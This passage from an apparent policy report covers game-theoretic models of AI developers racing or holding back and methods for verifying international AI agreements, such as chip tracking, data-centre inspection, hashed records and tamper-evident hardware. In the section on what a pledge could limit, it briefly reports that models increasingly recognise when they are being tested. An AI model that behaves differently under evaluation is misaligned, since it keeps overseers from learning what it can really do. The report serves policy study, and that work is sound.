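The modeled firms care only about profit, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also considered the harm a disaster does to everyone else. On the other hand, they agree about the size of the danger, and real developers might not.

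Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers a simpler test that works for any number of actors. It starts from five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, which harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
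5. Structural obstacles make agreements hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions guarantee that, in a single round, the only equilibrium is for everyone to seek an advantage. The fifth plays no part in the proof. Earlier versions of the paper, which first appeared in 2025, also presented as proved that this outcome persists. The November 2026 version corrects this to a hypothesis, because repeated dealings can sometimes sustain restraint.

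Suppose everyone holds back until someone detects a breach, and nobody does so afterwards. Let *G* be what an actor gains in one round by cheating while the others hold back, and *v* how much better universal restraint is for it than universal racing. Let *ψ* be the chance that others detect a breach, and *δ* the weight an actor gives the next round compared with this one. Restraint can last if, for every actor,

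(1 − *δ*)*G* ≤ *δψv*

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, *G* is 4 − 3 = 1 and *v* is 3 − 1 = 2. With certain detection, restraint can last if *δ* is at least one third. The minimum *δ* rises to one half when detection is 50% likely and to five sixths when it is 10% likely. A developer that expects the race to end soon gives little weight to later rounds, so even good inspection may not be enough. The formula also assumes no false alarms, and under this arrangement a single one would end restraint forever.

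Dasdan ranks the governance of transformative AI as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking rests on Dasdan's own scores, without measurements of *δ* or *ψ* for AI developers. The five conditions are useful mainly as a checklist. For example, if a developer could no longer profit by racing alone, the third condition would fail and the problem would change, even if enforcement remained difficult.

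### Paying a follower in knowledge

A rival that is far behind has little leverage when it threatens a new race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a deal that avoids this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

The model has two states, one of which starts with more knowledge of AI. In every round, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which brings benefits from then on, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later round, and the loser is made worse off. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the follower.

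Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to following their own interests, which usually means racing. The follower receives knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

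The deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three ahead refuses because it will probably win anyway. Both accept at a gap of two. Surprisingly, higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in this example, the follower would accept at any gap, but the leader would never share because it no longer feared a race enough.

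Paying the follower cash may fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. If the follower takes the cash and stops its research, the gap grows until it can no longer seriously challenge the leader. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and would resume the race shortly before that point. The leader expects this and would stop paying even earlier. By this reasoning, the deal never starts. Promises to share profits have the same general weakness. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare enough for the payments to last a long time.

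The agreement can survive some secrecy. Even if the leader cannot see the follower's research, the follower may not find it worthwhile to cheat when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do serious damage. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share knowledge on a fixed schedule. That arrangement could always collapse, because a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share and will appear to have cheated.

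Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Countries nearly able to build a bomb objected, and the final text included a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

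The treaty is weaker evidence than those figures suggest. Alliances also gave many countries a reason not to build a bomb, and Stafford and Trager cite research that found states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received civilian help, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1968, so the countries that gave them up knew roughly what position they were accepting, whereas a state that left transformative AI to its rival would have to guess. In the model, the harm from losing is fixed, so the winner cannot increase it. The model therefore helps with the promise not to race, but not with the promise not to exploit a lead.

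### A pledge that developers may refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that some risk-taking may be worthwhile, but that a regulator may not know how risky a new technology is until people are already using it. They ask whether developers could solve this problem themselves if they were free to join or refuse a binding pledge.

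Two developers compete over many rounds in a race of about 100 steps. Safe work costs 1 per round and advances at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main examples, advances at speed 1.5. Each round brings a small income, but the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which the developers split if they tie. A developer that did unsafe work may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

Because the prize is so large, the main results depend on speed and risk. Two unsafe developers finish faster than two safe ones, so their expected payoff per round is 1.5 times as large, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. They do better than two safe developers if the risk of disaster is below one third. But unsafe work also tends to spread at higher risks, up to about 78%, because a developer that works safely against an unsafe rival loses the race. When the risk is between one third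 and about 78%, developers would all be better off working safely but tend to end up working unsafely.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which does not require developers to work out the best strategy. They model a population of 100 developers that compete in pairs. Each developer tends to copy others that earn more, and occasionally tries a random strategy. They then calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

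The pledge takes effect only if both developers join, which makes it a conditional pledge. There are five strategies:

- Join, keep the pledge and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Join and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others.
- Join and cheat.
- Refuse and work safely anyway.
- Refuse and work unsafely.

Developers who join in good faith work unsafely if their partner refuses to join. Punishment slows a cheat by one unit, from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 in one version and by 1 in another. In a further version, an outside institution punishes the cheat, so the other developer is not slowed.

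The pledge produced different behaviour at different levels of risk, without anyone having to measure the risk first. When the risk was low, most developers refused the pledge and openly took risks. In the lower part of the middle range, developers who joined the pledge and punished those who broke it did best. At higher levels of risk, developers worked safely without needing a pledge.

Han and colleagues compared the pledge with a system that punished all unsafe work. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, that system suppressed risk-taking even at low risk, where the developers would have gained from it. When the burden was heavy, much unsafe work remained in the middle range. The pledge avoided the first problem because nobody punished developers that had never joined. Han and colleagues attribute its advantage in the middle range to joiners abandoning safe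 work when a rival refused the pledge, which kept the rival from exploiting their caution. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the study found similar levels of safety when some joiners worked safely even against developers that refused.

Without the sanction, neither signing a pledge nor being free to refuse one would have been enough. Some cheats survived when punishing them was a heavy burden, and a weaker institutional penalty gave worse results in the middle range.

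The case against punishing all risk-taking depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In this model, a disaster harms only the careless developer. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as two safe ones, so Han and colleagues count their risk-taking as good for society. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, the ratio would fall to 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9, and society would be better off if both worked safely. The developers would still refuse the pledge, because their own payoffs would not have changed. A voluntary pledge can solve a problem that developers have with each other, but it does not make them bear the harm they cause outsiders.

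The evolutionary method also best suits markets with many firms and repeated contests, where strategies that lose money disappear. Only a few developers build the most advanced AI, and they may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe.

### How far the payoffs decide the answer

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* is not a formal model, but its five factors that favour cooperation correspond closely to the numbers in one. Let *R* be the payoff when both developers show restraint, *P* when both race, *T* for racing alone and *S* for holding back alone. If a rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

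*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

High trust means a high *p*. Large shared gains raise *R*, and limited exposure keeps *S* from being too bad. *T* is low if a developer has little to gain by exploiting a rival's restraint, and a large shared loss if everyone races lowers *P*.

These factors can interact. In the original prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference unless a payoff also changes. Making a race more frightening can also give each developer a reason to convince the other that it is determined to race. If *P*, the payoff when both race, fell from 1 to −2 in that game, a developer would do best to hold back when it expected its rival to race, but to race when it expected its rival to hold back.

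The same paper proposes four ways to improve the numbers: correct false beliefs about the race, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of AI development to oversight, and reward companies that meet safety standards. It also says that being first may not be very valuable. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that they often do better than the leader. If that is true of AI, *T* is lower than most race models assume, and developers need less enforcement to hold back.

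### Whether transparency makes a race safer

The finding that knowledge can raise danger seems to conflict with proposals to inspect AI developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical examples that suggest better information can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many missiles his factories were making. American officials believed they were far behind and built rapidly. They learned the truth by 1961, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that race. But the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and they sped up their own satellite programme. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was less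 dangerous than many others.

Stafford and Trager's disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is largely about whether agreements are possible. Stafford and Trager argue that when developers choose only once, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. When choices repeat, the team can also hold back for as long as its rival does, but it needs information about its rival to do so. They add that the harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes from teams knowing exactly how to outdo each other, which is unrealistic while nobody knows what transformative AI requires. That objection weakens as the path becomes clearer. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

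The models therefore make a stronger case for transparency as part of an agreement than for transparency alone. Publishing how close two rivals are, with no limit on what either may do next, could encourage both to cut corners. The same information could make a limit credible if each could respond quickly to a breach. An agreement that later collapsed might leave the parties worse off than before, because each would know how close the other was. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a developer had kept its promise, not everything they had learned about its progress.

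### Strategies for three situations

A developer that cannot rely on promises may seek a lead large enough to let it be cautious. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes no risks once its lead is as large as its enmity. But the leader has to race to get that far ahead, and the follower may not be equally cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile or less capable follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap made the race more dangerous when enmity was high.

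Weakening a rival also widens the gap, but may make the rival more hostile. If a leader increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity rose from 0.6 to 0.9 as a result, its safety level would fall from 50% to 44%. Sabotage could also serve as a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Regulation can penalise companies in a more orderly way, but only those that a government can reach.

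The table shows which strategies the models favour in three situations. "Punished" covers any response that leaves a cheater worse off, including a rival resuming the race soon enough to do so.

| Situation | Strategies it favours | Reasons and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check conduct | Racing, seeking a lead large enough to afford caution, or weakening the rival | A developer cannot make its restraint depend on its rival's. Regulators face the same problem. Restraint may survive if both sides think racing is very dangerous. |
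| Others can check conduct, but breaches go unpunished | Pacing together if each side prefers restraint when the other shows it; otherwise seeking regulation or a safe lead | Seeing a rival hold back is enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers also need a penalty, which regulation could supply. |
| Others can check conduct and punish breaches | Pacing together under a binding pledge, with regulation where the risks fall on outsiders | Cheating no longer pays if detection is likely and the penalty large enough. Developers that see little danger to themselves may still refuse to join. |

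## How a pledge about AI development can be verified

The models above treat the chance of detecting a breach as a given. In practice, that chance depends on what developers promise to limit and how much they let inspectors see. A limit on the number of advanced chips is relatively easy to check because a few factories make all of them. A limit on a line of research is harder to check because the work may exist only in a few people's heads and on a few machines.

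### What a pledge could limit

The table lists five possible limits, from the most to the least visible from outside. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI.

| What the pledge limits | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Chip factories, sales, large buildings, power use | Chips sold earlier, or spread over small sites |
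| Size of a training run | Whether a site is big enough for one | What the chips inside are doing |
| A model's capability | How released products perform | Models that a developer uses only internally |
| Safety practice | Published policies and reports | Whether staff did what the policies describe |
| Kind of research | Published papers, hiring | Small experiments and unpublished ideas |

The ranking is approximate, because much also depends on how a developer words its pledge. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many safety rules can be stated as facts about a model, its data or its code. For example, an inspector could check whether a developer ran a named test at agreed points in training. Limits on capability are harder to check. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), nobody can yet establish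 an upper limit on what a model can do, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into checking four claims. If all four are true, the developer cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months.

1. The developer did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
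3. The known data centres did no other large job.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever breach is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of breaches of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres. A cheating developer would then hide a data centre, and in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from 1.1 to 3.3. Overlapping detection methods can lower that penalty. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, together they would have a 66% chance, and a penalty of about 1.5 would be enough.

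*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article that builds on its findings concludes that verification is possible but not trivial. Researchers have proposed many methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and counts up to a hundred in a single source.

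### Counting chips and tracing their sale

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

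Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory. Owners would then notify a registry whenever they sold or moved chips. Inspectors would visit the declared sites to check that a random sample of the chips was there, and cameras could show whether anyone moved chips between visits.

A registry shows who owns the chips and where they are, but not what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions of chips already sold, so a registry would start with a large gap. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Governments could use sales records, new laws and intelligence work to trace many of the chips already sold, but probably not all of them.

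Owners would have to let inspectors into their buildings but would not have to reveal any models or code. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach technically feasible today, if governments want it enough.

A less intrusive option is for chips to report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could use another device to impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state.

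### Finding and inspecting data centres

States can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and analysts can look for unusual demand on a power grid. These methods are available now and work best on very large sites. Scher and Thiergart think they may be effective for data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips, but would not base an agreement on them. A smaller site can pass for an ordinary data centre, and many other activities use a lot of power. But concealing a large site would be expensive and would involve more people who might reveal it.

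Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear facilities with their plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and inspectors could do the same for data centres. Scher describes two other precedents. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, though none has yet done so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and some AI companies have offered to embed outside evaluators in a similar way.

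Inspectors who visit a site can count its chips and see how they are connected, but they cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They could, however, use the connections to restrict what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to anything else. Such a group could still answer questions, because a slow link is enough to carry text, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge numerical updates. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the links, but would not need to see any code.

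It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), a non-expert's overview of the field, David (in Somerville) says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

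### Checking records against declared work

To check a working data centre, inspectors need reliable records of what its chips did. The developer must be able to supply these without revealing its models or its customers' data.

One solution is to give inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would work in four steps:

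1. It copies the traffic passing through the cable and calculates hashes of it.
2. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there check the data and report only whether it follows the rules.

If a developer altered records after hashing them, inspectors who checked those records would find that the hashes no longer matched. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The developer can also see every hash the inspectors receive, so it knows that nothing else is leaking to them.

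The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre through the cables. It does not prevent the work itself, and somebody would still have to watch the building in case results left another way. Devices on the faster links between chips could reveal more, but *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) lists unsolved problems with signal strength and manufacturing.

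### A worked example

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 4 × 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). A developer declares a 100-day run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations at a site with 10,000 chips. These figures are invented, but the checks are ones Baker and colleagues describe.

Inspectors first count the developer's chips and install tamper-evident power meters. The developer keeps its training code, its data and 10,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. It also keeps records of any other work the chips do. Inspectors receive hashes of all these records as the work proceeds.

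To check that the chips did the declared work, the inspector chooses 300 of the intervals between checkpoints at random. Computers in a secure facility then load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because hardware does not always perform calculations in exactly the same way.

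If 1% of the intervals are false, an inspector who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one false interval. Repeating those 300 takes 3% of the original computing time, or 25 days on 1,000 similar chips. If the developer had saved only 1,000 checkpoints, the same amount of computing would cover 30 longer intervals, and the inspector would have a 26% chance of finding a false one.

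Checking only a sample of intervals would probably not expose a false record that combined parts of different training runs, because the errors would occur only where the parts met. The inspector therefore needs quick tests that cover every interval, and evidence that the model's starting values and data order were random. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues warn that new kinds of false record might defeat them.

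To check whether the work followed the rules, the inspector calculates the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, then compares it with the limit. If the agreement requires safety tests, the facility can also run those on the finished model.

**Did the chips do anything else?** The meters show that all the chips were active throughout, totalling 24 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Chips never reach that speed in training, but Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve around half of it. At half speed, the declared run would take 20 million chip-hours. The developer has also declared 3 million chip-hours of other work, which the inspector has checked in the same way.

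| Efficiency of the training run | Declared run | Other declared work | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 million chip-hours | 3.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 60% | 16.7 million chip-hours | 3.0 million | 4.3 million |

At 50% efficiency, the unexplained time equals about 400 chips running for the whole period. But if the developer secretly reached 60%, it could have used about 1,800 chips for something else. An inspector who assumes 60% to be safe will suspect an honest developer that managed only 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, or checking whether the chips' pattern of power use matches the declared work.

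These checks cover one site. They cannot show that the developer has no chips elsewhere, so the inspector also needs a chip registry and human sources.

Some checks will fail by accident. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that inspectors cannot tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in their own software. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every failure as a breach, but cheating becomes safer if they accept every excuse. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

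### Prototypes in 2026

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes the engineers working on this technology as a small group. One of their companies is Amodo, a hardware firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot system for repeating declared work, which uses network devices and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

Another company, Lucid Computing, is building a test site at a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan to install verification equipment on two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips. The equipment will check where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they are running. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. The institute will try to defeat the equipment using a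 test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

An error of 10% would be too large in the worked example, where it could hide 2.4 million chip-hours. Lucid also acknowledges that nobody has solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not good enough for a treaty. It cites a review in which Amodo rated several parts of the field as "not on track", including the security of the computers that repeat the work and the physical security of the equipment. At the time, nobody had begun trying to defeat a system for repeating declared work.

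### Hardware that reports on or restricts its own use

AI chips could also produce their own records. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. These certificates could give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work with the fewest visits. Several companies sell or plan to sell chips with some of the necessary security features. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

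These features may not withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues describe cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in a chip once it is made, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed design in which a small, separate security component, the "guarantee processor", sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The processor can save samples of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work. It can also control which other chips the AI chip connects to and prevent it from running without a valid licence. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could add one version to existing chips, but would first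 have to locate them.

Rival states would each worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the device. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on the use of FlexHEGs between countries, suggests that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

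FlexHEGs are still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that plans for international agreements generally depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets. Under a ruleset, the chips themselves block prohibited work. This makes cheating harder, but whoever controls the rules could abuse them to disable a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

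If chips only report how they are used, it is up to the other parties to respond to a breach. An agreement that relies on such chips can still be stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if those parties notice the breach before the cheater has built a large lead.

Suppose the payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma are monthly and the contest lasts two years. If both developers show restraint, each gets 24 × 3 = 72. If one cheats and the other notices after three months and does the same, the first cheater gets 4 a month for three months and then 1 a month for the remaining 21, a total of 33. A developer therefore gains by cheating only if the three-month lead brings a lasting benefit worth more than 39. If a lead brings no lasting benefit, a developer gains only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than 16 months. Verification alone may therefore be enough to deter cheating as long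 as rivals can catch up.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal any kind of breach, including a hidden data centre that no instrument would detect. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors could begin interviewing staff and setting up whistleblower programmes without waiting for new technology.

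Inspectors would hold interviews on agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies. Whistleblowers come forward voluntarily, but may need help to recognise a breach and report it safely. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can spot false statements. Developers would also send many employees on regular private visits to the inspectors' office, so a whistleblower's visit would not stand out.

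Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Scher cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

These methods are less effective against a small, loyal team whose members each know only part of the project. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. Interviews do not require access to a developer's computers, but they can be very intrusive for employees. Scher lists research into lie detection as a possible measure, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. National intelligence agencies could look for breaches without the developer's cooperation, though other countries might struggle to check their evidence.

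### Why limits on research are the hardest to check

An agreement that limited only compute would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips. Scher therefore argues that a lasting halt would also have to restrict research.

Much of this research requires little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. In the worked example, even the lower figure for unexplained time, 1 million chip-hours, would be enough for about 1,800 projects of 10²¹ operations each.

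Inspectors would also struggle to define what to look for, because the same staff, chips and software can serve both permitted and prohibited research, and it is hard to predict what a result will lead to. Developers could register their plans in advance, and AI systems could check all the developers' code for prohibited work. But inspectors would then have to be sure that they were seeing all the code and that nobody could fool the AI. Such close monitoring could leak secrets or help a government suppress legitimate research.

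Secret research is easier to detect when researchers try to use its results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need a lot of computing power to find out which are useful. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code for every training run at the large, declared data centres. This would not stop the secret experiments, but it could keep their results out of the largest training runs.

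The number of people capable of this research is also fairly small, in the tens of thousands by Scher's estimate, and many would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

Of the 28 measures in Scher's paper, whistleblowers and intelligence work look most useful for finding secret projects. Both become less effective as AI takes over the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but might no longer need a team of researchers who could reveal it.

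## Why states refuse inspection, and what the United States and China might accept

Many of these checks work only if a state lets inspectors in, and states have usually refused. A state that plans to cheat has an obvious reason to refuse, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state that means to keep its word can have one too, because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an attacker.

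### When no level of inspection is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build new weapons, and its rival could respond by attacking or arming too. In each round, the rival proposes how to divide whatever they dispute. The first state decides whether to accept, whether to admit inspectors, and whether to pay for a secret weapons programme that may fail. Under an arms control deal, the state that could arm gets a larger share in return for not arming, and loses it if its rival catches it cheating.

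Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state would rather keep its reward for complying than gamble on a secret programme. But they must not reveal so much that the rival would rather use the information in a war than keep the deal. Inspection therefore has a minimum level, needed to deter cheating, and a maximum level, needed to protect the inspected state. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even though one would benefit both. This is another commitment problem, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn.

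The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. Peace is worth 10 to the two states together. Without a deal, the rival attacks at once and ends up with 5, while the other state gets 3. A secret programme lowers the payoff of the state running it by 0.1 per round and has a 20% chance of success in each round. If it succeeds, the newly armed state's position is worth 8. Both states value each round 10% less than the one before. Spies and satellites alone have a 10% chance per round of detecting the programme. The table shows what happens if inspectors raise that chance but also learn things that would help the rival in a war, at the inspected state's expense.

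| Rival's gain in a war for every 10 points of extra detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | No limit | A deal is possible |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | A deal is possible |
| 0.4 | 51% | 38% | No deal |

The minimum rises with the leak because a rival that could gain more by attacking must receive a larger share of the benefits of peace, which leaves less to reward the other state for complying.

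Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection leaked nothing useful, some level of inspection would support a deal however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, a rival would notice cheating immediately and respond as it would have without a deal, so neither side would risk anything by trying one, and both could save the cost of an arms race. This assumes that inspectors with enough access could detect any breach. That may be true of missile factories, but it is doubtful for AI research that needs only a few chips.

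The trade-off is worse when inspectors must look more closely and when there are other secrets nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The plants that make the material are large, few and slow, so inspectors could monitor them without visiting many other places. Turning the material into a bomb is a small enough job that a state could do it at almost any military base and disguise it as tests of conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to search the bases and would learn a lot about them.

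### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had earlier hidden so much of these programmes that the United States discovered important parts only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies were therefore not reassured by the later lack of evidence.

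Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents organise coups. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The presidential palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but Saddam lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

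Captured tapes of Saddam's meetings support this account, because they record senior officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that full inspections would have prevented the war. This is less certain, because Washington might not have left Saddam in power even with proof of disarmament. Removing the regime had been official American policy since 1998.

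### What inspectors could learn about AI

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing an inspector could steal from an AI developer. A rival with enough chips could run a stolen model as soon as it had copied the file. Inspectors who read training code could learn methods that took years to develop. They might also find out what the armed forces use AI for, since the same companies and data centres can serve civilian and military customers.

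The United States and China would have different fears about inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer for states with a free press and privately owned facilities, because less about them is secret. American data centres fit this description better than Chinese ones. But American developers have the strongest models, so they have more to lose from the theft of weights and methods.

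China might worry more about revealing how far behind it is. Similarly, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would show that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. An inspector who counted China's AI chips would learn how much computing power it had, even if every chip was doing permitted work. American officials could use that figure to decide how much to tighten export controls.

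Unlike Iraq, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so nothing an inspector found in a data centre would make invading either country attractive. Satellites can already locate the largest sites, so a visit would add little for anyone planning to bomb them. Information that helped with theft or sabotage would be more dangerous.

### How far inspectors can learn only whether a state complied

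Inspectors can sometimes check something without seeing it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles that satellites could not reliably count because they sat on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realised that it could not accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to American stealth technology and radar. The negotiators instead agreed on much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

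The hashes and secure checking facilities proposed for AI follow the same principle. They are most promising when inspectors already know where the chips are and have a narrow question to answer, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit.

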